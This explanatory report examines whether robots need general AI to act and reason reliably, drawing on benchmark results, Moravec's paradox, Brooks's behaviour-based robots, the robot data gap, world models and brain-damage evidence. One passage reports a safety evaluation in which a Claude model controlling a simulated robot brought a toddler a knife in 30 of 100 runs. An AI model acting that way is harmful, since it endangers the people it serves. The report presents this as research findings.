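# Whether robots need general AI to act and reason reliably in the physical world

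## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in them under the control of a program. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote that program for one job in one place, typically for a machine like the welding arm in a car factory. More recently, researchers have tried to run robots with general-purpose AI models, the same systems that answer questions, write software and prove theorems. People disagree about whether a robot needs that kind of general ability to act and reason reliably in the physical world, and whether the ability would be enough.

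The dispute arises because an AI model can do well on hard academic tests and still fail at some physical tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a simulated robot arm and told it to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. The model kept trying to grasp from above, and the microwave door kept blocking the arm. It finished the task only when the researchers gave it a record of the arm movements from an expert's run. On real robots, with no demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 40% of trials. It reliably picked up an object and put it down elsewhere, but it failed some more constrained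 tasks every time.

Household robots are also far from dependable. Figure, a Californian robot maker, tested its humanoid on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to it. The robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* noted that they had not yet been independently peer reviewed.

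### The abilities in question

*General capability* means how well one system does across many different intellectual tasks. People usually estimate it from a broad set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with comparable scores. OpenAI's results for Astra, for example, range from office work and programming to science and computer security. A record score on a single test can be misleading. In OpenAI's own table, Astra is ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) but behind it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests (61.2 to 65.7).

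*Text-based performance* means results on tasks whose input and output are words, code or symbols. A GPQA question is a clear case, while code that drives a robot is a misleading one. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote Python programs to control the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The best programs kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers judged long enough to demonstrate stable balance. The models produced only text, but they were scored on whether the robot stayed up.

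That makes it a test of *physical competence*, the ability to produce movements that bring about an intended change in the world, such as walking, grasping or inserting. A robot that gets a towel folded shows this competence, but one that only issues the right command does not. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, point out that an agent can reach a seat and issue the action "sit" without ending up seated, so their evaluation checks the final state and ignores whether the agent reports that it has finished. A robot can also be competent at some physical tasks and not others. The full title of The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) goes on to name the laundry as the real test.

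*Situational reasoning* means working out what a particular real setting calls for, including settings nobody prepared the system for. If a resident is cooking at a stove, for example, a household robot should leave it on. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark of simulated homes, Google's Gemma model switched the stove off while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight additional homes that included this task. Answering correctly about a written version of such a scene is a different, easier task. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations when it controlled the robot. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the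 30% rate is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home, but the difference between the two formats is still informative. One likely reason for it is that a written scenario already includes the facts that matter (there is a toddler, that object is a knife), whereas a robot has to find them in camera images.

A system is *robust* if it still succeeds when objects, lighting, layout, wording or events differ from those in training. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, one system's success rate fell from 53.9% in conditions like those of its training to 34.3% in changed conditions. A system can do well in one place without being robust. On 174 combinations of home and task in ten further *HomeLoop* homes, Gemma succeeded in 42.0%, compared with the 60.3% expected from its results on the same tasks in the main house. A scripted program had completed all 174,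 so all were possible. Much of the difficulty in open settings comes from the *long tail*, the many situations that are individually rare but together common.

Sources also differ on what "zero-shot" means. Zhou and colleagues use it for tasks the model attempts with no demonstration and no robot policy trained for the task. Figure uses it for homes the robot has never seen, even though the robot had practised the same chores elsewhere. This report uses the first, stricter sense because Figure's trials test robustness to new homes but don't show what the robot would do with a chore it had never practised.

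### How a robot system is put together

Most systems of this kind have four parts. The sensors include cameras, gauges in the joints that measure the arm's position, and sometimes touch sensors. A planner breaks an instruction such as "put the mug in the microwave" into steps. A *policy*, a trained program, maps what the robot senses to what it does next. A motor controller, usually conventional software, turns a target such as "hand three centimetres to the left" into joint movements. Then the cameras take new images and the cycle repeats.

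In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, Astra was both planner and policy. At each turn it used the images and the arm's position to choose a hand movement of at most 20 centimetres and a rotation of at most 90 degrees. The controller carried this out in increments of up to one centimetre, rejected movements that the joints could not make, and returned new images and the remaining error. The controller did not guarantee that the arm would avoid the furniture, so Astra had to choose movements that did. The microwave door is an example of how this could go wrong.

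A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes in images and text and answers in text. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its three usual components: an encoder that turns an image into numbers, a projector that converts those numbers into the same format as text, and a large language model that reasons over both. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a VLM trained further on robot data to output movements. Google's RT-2 did this by representing movements as text tokens, the small units a language model reads and writes, so that it could generate movements the same way it generated text. The pretrained general model inside a VLA is its *backbone*. Some designs pair the backbone with a smaller, faster "action expert" and pass internal signals between the two. In hierarchical designs, a planner produces something a person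 can read, such as a list of subtasks or a set of points on an object, and a separate policy acts on it. Developers can then improve the planner or the policy separately.

The last distinction is about what chooses the robot's movements. Under *direct control*, the general model chooses each motor command or hand movement. Under *high-level control*, it gives instructions to a separate policy that carries out the movement. Berman and colleagues, for example, had models steer a four-legged robot by sending forward, sideways and turning speeds to a pretrained walking policy. In intermediate cases, the model writes a controller or trains one by trial and error. Direct control also varies in degree. A model that chooses only where the hand goes leaves the joints to the motor controller, which has no role if the model chooses every motor's torque. Control gets harder with more *degrees of freedom*,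 the independent ways a robot's joints can move. The arm in these tests has seven, the four-legged robot 12 and the humanoid 29. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position by controlling its joints.

Berman and colleagues found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A robotics score therefore describes a model together with its body and interface, and quoting it for the model alone is a mistake. Speed is part of the reason. Real-time control of the legged robots would need about 83 decisions a second, and the models managed 0.2 to 0.4, so the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed. The Galbot Team (2026) also paused the simulation in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, where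 a 30-second locomotion run took 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours. Paused tests can show that a model picks a workable movement, but not that it would pick one in time to keep the robot from falling.

### Required, sufficient or helpful

People who argue about whether robots "need" general AI often have different claims in mind. If general capability is *required*, no machine without it acts reliably, and a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim. For fixed routines the counterexamples are everywhere: Market Business News cites the International Federation of Robotics for a count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025, a figure that covers industrial robots of every kind. These include *narrow systems*, machines that engineers build or train for one task or one limited setting. What remains in dispute is whether general capability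 is required in places that nobody has arranged for the robot's convenience. (Some definitions of artificial general intelligence include physical tasks, which would make the answer yes by stipulation. Defining general capability by intellectual tasks keeps the question open.)

If general capability is *sufficient*, a system with enough of it will act reliably once connected to a suitable body. Astra's 40% counts against this at the present level of capability. But the claim is hard to refute conclusively, because a defender can always reply that the model isn't capable enough yet, or that the gripper or the slow connection caused the failure.

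*Helpful* is the weakest claim and the easiest to test. It means that success increases with general capability when everything else stays the same. Figure ran a controlled comparison that held the task-specific data and other training conditions constant, and found 56% success with pretraining on a dataset of human behaviour against 9% without it. But the comparison varied exposure to human behaviour. A test of general capability would have to replace a weaker general model with a stronger one in the same robot.

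### Three hypotheses

The *carry-over* hypothesis is that general capability brings physical skill with it. Isola (2026) takes a position close to this in *Robot-Use Agents*. He pictures a general model controlling any robot with an internet connection, and thinks the old objections (too slow, poor spatial sense, weak physical understanding) are starting to weaken with the newest models. He acknowledges that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that delay and reliability remain problems, though he expects both can be solved.

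According to the *separate-bottlenecks* hypothesis, the two abilities improve for different reasons, and progress in one barely changes the other. A *bottleneck* is the ability whose improvement would most raise overall success if the others stayed the same. A precursor of the hypothesis is Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what people find easy is hard for machines. *VICTR* (2026) reports a pilot study in which Astra controlled two robot arms directly, and concludes that the model is already a capable planner but that "physical execution remains the bottleneck". The paper is mainly about its own robot-specific policy, so this judgement comes from a competitor, though one well placed to make it.

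The *division-of-labour* hypothesis is that robots need general capability for situational reasoning but not for movement. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) gives it some support. None of the five trained robot policies in that study succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of its common-sense tasks. They scored 0% when the target was inside a container, and none succeeded on object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. But these failures may have a simpler explanation than a lack of general intelligence. The container tasks were plausibly unlike anything in the policies' training, and the policies that failed on object permanence could not handle past observations. A developer might be able to add that kind of memory to a fairly narrow system.

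The hypotheses come apart most clearly in what they predict:

| Test | Carry-over | Separate bottlenecks | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger general model takes direct control of the same robot | Success rises with the model's general capability | Success changes little | Decisions improve, movements hardly |
| A narrow system trains on one movement in fixed conditions | General models catch up without such training | It can become excellent | It can become excellent |
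| Something happens that nobody prepared for | A general model both decides and acts well | A high benchmark score is no guide to how the robot copes | A narrow system fails, and a general model at least gives the right instruction |
| Developers add robot data and keep the general model fixed | Small gain | Large gain | Large gain in movement, small gain in strange situations |

One hypothesis could be right for walking and another for clearing up after a dinner party, so a result on one task does not settle the question for other tasks.

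### Why the weaker ability sets the limit

An illustration with invented numbers makes the idea of a bottleneck more exact. Suppose a robot correctly works out what to do in 90% of attempts and, when it has, carries the movement through in 35%. If a wrong understanding never leads to success, then

success = understanding × execution = 0.9 × 0.35 ≈ 0.32.

Raising understanding from 0.9 to 1 would raise success only to 0.35, while doubling execution from 0.35 to 0.70 would raise it to 0.63. Doubling is a bigger change, but execution also matters more per percentage point, with each extra point adding 0.9 of a point to success, compared with 0.35 for understanding. If the two starting numbers were swapped, understanding would be the bottleneck.

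The scores Huang and colleagues report for Astra, 80.3% on task planning and 41.8% on manipulation, cannot be used as such factors. Multiplying them would be meaningless because they come from different sets of tasks, and the manipulation tasks also require understanding.

The formula also leaves out second attempts. If the robot in the illustration notices a failed grasp and can try once more, with the same chance of success and the scene undisturbed, execution rises from 0.35 to 1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58 and overall success to about 0.52, even though the robot's movements are no better. Noticing the failure depends partly on understanding, so general capability could improve execution by making retries possible. This makes the two factors less separate than multiplying them implies.

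Longer tasks are harder to complete reliably. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to recover, completes ten steps in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it does so about 90% of the time. Figure's 56% would correspond to roughly 94% per step if its chores consisted of ten equally hard and independent steps, which they surely don't. Huang and colleagues similarly count a planning task as a success only if all of its conditions hold at the end. Scores for partial progress can therefore be much higher than success rates. In *X2Real*, a policy named DreamZero completed 4.85% of its tasks in familiar conditions but had a progress score of 34.21 out of 100.

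## Arguments from evolution, the brain and the supply of data

Most of the arguments about what holds robots back are older than the models that could be used to test them. The oldest dates from the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to the computers that ran their reasoning programs. Those programs could already solve logic and calculus problems about as well as a college freshman. But Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

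### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had generalized this contrast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. Roboticists still cite Moravec's paradox. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot policies, pointed out that language models can solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

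Moravec also had an explanation, which is more contestable than the observation:

1. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract reasoning for perhaps 100,000.
2. The longer selection works on an ability, the more elaborate and efficient its machinery becomes.
3. Elaborate machinery is hard to rebuild, however effortless the ability feels to its owner.

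If this is true, engineers should expect machines to reason well long before they move well. Moravec extrapolated from the retina, the best-understood large circuit in the nervous system, to estimate that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second. He judged that an ordinary computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

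The evolutionary timeline is weaker evidence than it looks. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, contains an early objection that most of evolution's time apparently went into lower forms of life, perhaps into cells that had not yet evolved sex. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks used a similar timeline to argue that reason is "rather simple" once an animal can move and react. But by the dates in his *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), about 3 billion of life's 3.5 billion years had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. Those 3 billion years are little evidence of how hard it is to see a cup and pick it up.

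It is also doubtful that a skill must be hard to build because it is elaborate in animals. According to the same 1976 comments, engineers can use some designs that evolution can't reach, so the way animals acquired a skill may not be the only way to get it. Reasoning may also be older than it seems. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) suggests that reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning to acquire without that foundation. Moravec himself thought that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it, which is hard to reconcile with calling reasoning simple.

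Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts the observation itself. Nobody has taken a fair sample of tasks, measured how hard each is for people and for machines, and plotted one against the other. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines (playing soccer) or the reverse (searching the web). They take little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Anyone who leaves out those two groups will find a strong negative correlation among the rest, even if none exists across all tasks.

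This is a good objection to the paradox as a law, but a weaker one to its use in robotics, where the claim is about two particular abilities that plainly differ. Narayanan also argues that machines reason well only in closed domains like chess, and that open-ended work in law or science remains unsolved. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on research-level mathematics has since weakened that argument, although mathematics problems with checkable answers are closer to chess than a legal dispute is.

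His best counterexample is computer vision, which was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Vision is about as old and as optimised as any animal ability. A defender of Moravec can reply that computers still succeeded at chess first, so the order was right. But the evolutionary explanation gave no reason to expect them to succeed at vision more than a decade before laundry.

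Robots lacked more than computing power. Moravec expected "universal robots" between 2000 and 2010, once a robot could carry a computer capable of a billion operations per second. He thought some of them would cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Ordinary computers passed that speed long ago, but robots that could cook such meals did not follow.

Erdil (2024) improves on this argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. Erdil proposes that machines learn to do a task earlier if evolution put little optimisation pressure on it and if developers can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. A skill can be old without having been under much pressure. Basic communication is old, for example, but being good at it brings little advantage in a species whose other members are bad at it.

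Both factors predict that hand movements will be hard for robots, since evolution optimised them heavily and the data are scarce. Separating the factors requires abilities for which their predictions differ. Object recognition is ancient, but the internet supplied photographs in bulk. Walking is ancient too, but simulators can supply unlimited practice, and walking robots now learn well from them. Skilled hands are much younger than legs, and robots still handle objects unreliably. In all three cases the supply of data predicts the outcome better than evolutionary age does. Three cases chosen with hindsight don't prove much (Narayanan's complaint about sampling also applies here), but they are a reason to take the data argument seriously.

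### Brooks and action without a world model

Brooks drew a different lesson from the same timeline. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that AI should have started with sensing and acting instead of symbolic reasoning. In his view, a robot only has to sense the right parts of a room often enough. It should not build a symbolic description of the room and reason over that, because the room itself is always complete and up to date.

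His robots worked in layers, each of which connected sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer of a robot named Allen treated each sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle that weakened with the square of the distance. The sum of the pushes gave the direction to move. A second layer chose a new direction to wander in about every ten seconds, and a third steered towards distant places, while the avoidance layer kept running. Another program combined two unreliable visual routines, a blob tracker and a motion detector, and switched between them whenever either failed. The robot followed a black trash can on a string, a toy car and a pink plastic flamingo, although nothing in the program represented an object.

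That is physical competence, and even a kind of robustness, without general capability, but it may not extend to household work. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) took Brooks to be claiming that something like 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and looked for where the claim fails. Kirsh conceded that even a jigsaw puzzle may need little thought if the shapes and the picture constrain each move tightly enough. But he argued that a creature with concepts can notice that two things share a property, ask whether a third has it too, recognise an individual it met yesterday, and consider what would happen if things were different. Taking advice and preparing for later both depend on these abilities. Brooks's supporters could object that such thinking is too slow to control behaviour, but Kirsh cited ordinary speech, in which people choose among dozens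 of words within hundreds of milliseconds.

A robot that uses the world as its own model has trouble with whatever it can't currently sense. Its cameras can't see the cups inside a closed cupboard, for example. The robot policies in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* that failed on objects in containers may have failed for this reason. Brooks's examples therefore fit the division-of-labour hypothesis quite well, since the tasks his robots did reliably were ones where the relevant facts were in view.

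Moravec and Brooks also believed the reverse, that the mind depends on the body. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), Moravec observed that nearly all natural systems with abilities like those AI aims at are large mobile animals, and in *Robots That Rove* (1985) he concluded that intelligence seems to follow from mobility. Brooks held that symbols are of little use without careful physical grounding, citing as evidence that the symbol-based mobile robots of the time performed worse than his own. Language models have since learned to write software and prove theorems without a body. This is strong evidence against the view that physical skill must come first, but it leaves open whether physical skill then follows automatically.

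### The 100,000-year data gap

Text was already on the internet when developers wanted to train language models on it. Nobody had been uploading the motor commands of robots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this difference into a number. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a robot remotely through a task while the system records video and joint positions, came to about one year. Many people and robots had collected it in a little under a year. At that rate,

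time to close the gap = (100,000 − 1) years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year ≈ 100,000 years.

The larger figure is easy to check. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading that much text nonstop would take about 86,000 years. The conclusion rests on several assumptions that are much less certain than this calculation.

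One assumption behind the calculation is that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which is less than two years counted around the clock, and handles objects better than any robot does. Evolution had already shaped the child's brain, so this doesn't show that two years would be enough for a machine. But robot policies also have a head start, because their backbones have already trained on the web. How many hours of robot data this saves is an empirical question, and the calculation sets the saving at zero.

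Another assumption is that hours are the right unit for measuring data. A robot that records its joints 50 times a second produces 180,000 readings per joint in an hour, while a person reads about 15,000 words in that time. But a welding robot's readings are nearly the same every hour. Goldberg himself notes that industrial robots work around the clock and that their tasks vary too little to teach a general-purpose machine much. The data's usefulness depends on its variety, and the number of years recorded is a poor measure of that variety.

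The estimate's weakest assumption now is that data is collected at a constant rate. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI said it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. On the company's own figures, it had about 31 years of data and was adding about 59 years' worth every year. At that rate, the wait would fall from 100,000 years to roughly 1,700. If the total doubled every year instead, it would pass 100,000 years of data in under 12 years. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the growth rate, it is more useful as a description of the gap in 2025 than as a forecast.

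Goldberg also considers two substitutes for teleoperation, simulation and video, and finds both inadequate. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Manipulation is harder to simulate because it depends on friction, small deformations and exactly where surfaces touch, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would fill about a third of the gap even if every minute were useful. He also does not expect anyone in the foreseeable future to work out how to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images.

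However, developers may not need to solve it. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that the ability to learn robot tasks from videos of people emerges as its models get larger, and Figure's large gain from pretraining on human behaviour is consistent with this. Although neither result shows that video can convey how a slipping glass feels, both suggest that approximate records of human movement are more useful than the editorial allowed.

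Goldberg proposes putting robots to work early, using conventional engineering to make them reliable enough, and letting them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a package-sorting company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages, although all of the data comes from a narrow range of tasks. He accepts that learned, general-purpose robots will arrive eventually, and disputes only how soon. He restated the case in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026). The Robot Report describes a companion article in *Science Robotics* on the "heated debate" among his fellow roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on engineering.

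The data argument supports the view that general AI and robotics have separate bottlenecks, but only while recordings are scarce, and that shortage can end. In *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, Lambert (2023) makes a stronger version of the argument. He writes that a language model could give a robot basic reasoning about objects and directions but would not tell it how to set its motor voltages. He gives this as part of the reason developers have to build robot datasets and can't simply scrape them. Astra's 40% success rate on a real arm shows that a general model can now choose some workable hand movements without a robot-specific policy, though a conventional controller still moved the joints.

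More data would not remove every obstacle. In a talk that AI Engineer (2025) summarised, Springenberg of Physical Intelligence treated robotics' lack of a data source equivalent to the web as a major open research question, but he also pointed out that a pretrained backbone must be adapted before it can produce actions as fast as a robot needs them.

### Whether a long tail calls for general intelligence

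A further argument is that robots would still be unreliable outside the factory even if the data arrived and they became good at ordinary grasping and carrying. In its strongest form, the argument starts from the premise that nobody can list everything that might go wrong in an open setting. McCarthy's example was a rowboat, which needs oars and fitting rowlocks, all unbroken. However long the list of requirements becomes, someone can always add to it. Each omitted case is rare, but together they happen constantly. A system without general intelligence can handle only the cases its programmers or training data covered. Handling the rest takes knowledge of people, objects and purposes, and the ability to combine that knowledge on the spot, which is what people mean by general intelligence. On this view, a robot must have general intelligence to act reliably in an open world.

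The claim about frequency is sound, and simple numbers show why. Imagine that a home can produce 10,000 kinds of unusual event, each of which happens once in 100,000 hours on average. Together they happen once every ten hours. After T hours of varied training, the chance that a given kind has never come up is e^(−T/100,000), so

rate of events of a kind never seen before = 0.1 × e^(−T/100,000) per hour.

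After 100,000 hours of training, the robot would meet something new about every 27 hours, and after 270,000 hours, about every 150 hours. The real distribution of rare events is probably worse, because some kinds of event are far rarer than others. If the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the rate of new events is inversely proportional to only the square root of training time, so ten times the data cuts that rate by a factor of about three.

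A system without general intelligence will not necessarily fail when it meets a new kind of event. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computerisation would depend on whether programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts how developments in machine learning overturned this prediction. A trained system can often handle cases that nobody listed, though some more reliably than others. A policy that has grasped 500 kinds of mug will probably manage the next one, but it may fail on a mug glued to the table. An event that no programmer listed causes a failure only if it is also new to the trained policy.

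Many exceptions may also call for only a few responses. A robot that meets a sleeping dog, a wet floor or a collapsed shelf can stop and call someone in each case. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in. This approach is practical, but the robot has to notice that something is wrong and be able to stop safely, which it can't do if it is holding a pan of hot oil. The approach also relies on the general intelligence of the person who takes the call. A fleet with remote helpers therefore shows that the robots can do without general intelligence, but not that the whole service can. Driverless cars are the most developed test of this approach, since they meet rare situations at scale and their operators keep people on call.

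Brooks would have objected to the whole approach. He used the word "puzzlitis" for the habit of proving a system's generality with the most obscure case it might face. He argued that such cases seldom arise, and that the machinery for solving them makes the system more complicated and so less robust. This objection has some force for hand-built programs, where each exception needs its own code, but less where the rare cases are dangerous. A household robot that is right 99.9% of the time about what is safe to hand a toddler is still not acceptable.

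Earlier arguments of this form have a poor record. Researchers once described computer vision, language understanding and dealing with unexpected events as *AI-complete*, meaning that a machine could solve them only if it had general intelligence. Machines then became good at recognising objects while still being unable to do most other things. Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that sufficiently useful robots don't need full human-scale brainpower.

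These arguments support only a narrower claim, that a robot working unsupervised among people needs broad situational reasoning, and that this reasoning must be broader the more freedom and responsibility the robot has. This is less than general capability as benchmarks measure it, because knowing that a resident is still cooking has little to do with answering graduate-level science questions. A general model may be the easiest way to get this reasoning, since such models have already learned a lot about kitchens and toddlers. But Gemma's failures in *HomeLoop*'s stove test show that a general model can lack it too.

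### Whether text can teach physical understanding

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models are missing something more basic than practice. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared their training data with what a small child sees. About 20 megabytes a second pass through the optic nerves, on his estimate, so that by the age of four

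16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

have reached the brain. A large language model of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which is 50 times less. He concluded that most knowledge of the physical world comes from observation and interaction, that text contains little of it, and that machines should learn *world models*, internal models that predict how a scene will change, from video and other sensory data.

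LeCun estimated that reading the text would take 170,000 years at eight hours a day, so he and Goldberg are describing roughly the same body of data. It is enormous compared with what robots have if measured in reading time, but small compared with what a toddler has seen if measured in bytes. Both arguments depend heavily on the choice of unit, and neither unit measures how much a learner can extract. One objection to LeCun is that successive moments of vision are almost identical, so most of his 10¹⁵ bytes add no new information. He answers that this redundancy is exactly what lets a system learn by predicting one part of its input from another. That is plausible, but it means that the factor of 50 can't be a ratio of knowledge.

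Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, makes a related argument in her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*. She argues that language models have knowledge that isn't grounded in space, and that AI needs *spatial intelligence*, meaning models that can represent and generate consistent three-dimensional worlds and predict what an action will do in them. She and LeCun have both founded companies to build world models, which gives them a commercial interest in the conclusion, though they held their views before founding them.

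Models have learned more about the physical world from text alone than one might expect. The programs that language models wrote in *Claude plays robotics* could briefly balance a simulated four-legged robot, which takes some grasp of forces, though it falls well short of walking. A stronger reply to the argument against text-only learning is that the leading models no longer learn from text alone. Astra takes in images, and many others have trained on video as well. The argument hardly applies to these systems unless it explains why adding images to a language model is the wrong way to combine the two. LeCun's explanation is that a model should predict abstract features of a scene and ignore unpredictable detail, but this is a proposal about architecture rather than an objection to learning from text.

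Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model built on his approach, gives the proposal some support. In 2025 its developers reported training it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. If results like that extend to harder tasks, video would substitute for much of the robot data that Goldberg considers missing. Yet the developers still needed some robot data, and the argument that words can't teach a robot how hard to grip a wet glass also applies to video, because video doesn't record force or touch.

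### Evidence from brains and animals

Brain damage in people and animals seems to offer direct evidence on whether thinking and physical skill are separate, because it can remove one and spare the other. The clearest evidence is on language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of *aphasia*, the loss of language after brain damage. Some people who can barely produce or understand a sentence can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out causes and effects. In healthy people, the brain areas that process language are largely inactive during such tasks.

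In *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016) scanned people's brains while they watched films of unstable block towers. The participants judged either which way a tower would fall or, as a control, whether it contained more blue or more yellow blocks. Certain parietal and frontal areas were more active when they predicted the fall than when they compared the colors. These areas overlap with those used to plan actions and handle tools, but also partly with those active in many kinds of demanding mental tasks, so the study does not isolate a physics module separate from general reasoning.

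Brain damage can also impair either knowledge about tools or the ability to use them while largely sparing the other. In *apraxia*, which often follows damage to the left side of the brain, a patient who is not paralysed may be able to name a hammer and say what it is for, but not show how to use it. Hodges, Spatt and Patterson (1999) found the opposite pattern in patients with semantic dementia, who had lost much of their knowledge of familiar objects but could still choose and use unfamiliar tools to solve mechanical puzzles.

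Crows can improvise tools without language. Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) gave a New Caledonian crow named Betty a straight piece of wire and a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube. She bent the wire into a hook, lifted the bucket out, and did the same in most later trials. Biologists afterwards saw wild New Caledonian crows bending twigs while making tools, so Betty may have been adapting an inherited habit rather than inventing a new one. Even so, she fitted a new material to a new problem, though she would score nothing on any intellectual benchmark. This is evidence that improvised physical action does not require general capability in the benchmark sense, although a crow's range is narrow compared with what people want from a household robot.

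There are good reasons to doubt that these findings carry over to machines, as they would need to do to support the separate-bottlenecks hypothesis. Brain damage shows which abilities an adult can lose separately, but not whether those abilities developed separately or whether improving one would leave the other unchanged. The patient who can't use a hammer had working hands when learning about hammers. Even in healthy adults, thinking and acting overlap. Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain* describes experienced Tetris players who turn the pieces on the screen to help work out where they fit, even though they could turn them in their heads.

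Engineers can also divide the work differently than the brain does. In a model like RT-2, the same network produces words and movements, and training on one can change how it does the other. People with aphasia can lose language and still reason, which suggests that the human brain does not reason in its language areas, yet developers got machines to reason largely by training them on text. Machines might also learn to move in a way that departs from how the brain is organized. The brain's separate systems for language, physical prediction and tool use work together well, so a robot with separate parts for these is a reasonable design, but this doesn't rule out a single network learning all three.

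## Question-and-answer tests of physical and everyday reasoning

Researchers can test an AI model's reasoning about the physical world separately from its ability to act in it by leaving out the robot. They show the model a photograph, a video or a written description, ask a question about it and score the answer. In the formula success = understanding × execution, these tests measure part of understanding. Researchers can give the same questions to dozens of models, and an imprecise gripper can't cause a failure.

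A wrong answer doesn't always mean a robot would fail. Most people can't say to the centimetre how far away a cup is, but they pick it up easily because they adjust their hand as they reach for it. A robot that takes new images after each small movement can also succeed with a rough estimate. Feedback helps less when the robot is wrong about what it should do.

### Five benchmarks

*Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about nearly 290 videos of real indoor scenes. A model might have to count the chairs in a flat, or say whether the sofa would be to the left of someone standing at the stove and facing the television. Numerical questions give partial credit, so a model's average score combines right answers with near misses. An answer earns a tenth of a point for each of ten error limits it meets, from 50% down to 5%. If the true distance is 4 metres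 and the model answers 3.5, the 12.5% error is within eight of the limits, so the answer scores 0.8.

The questions in ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering) are closer to the decisions a robot has to make. According to LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, the test has 400 multiple-choice questions about images, covering topics such as trajectories, the choice of action and scenes viewed from several angles. A question might show a gripper beside a mug and ask which of several directions to move the gripper.

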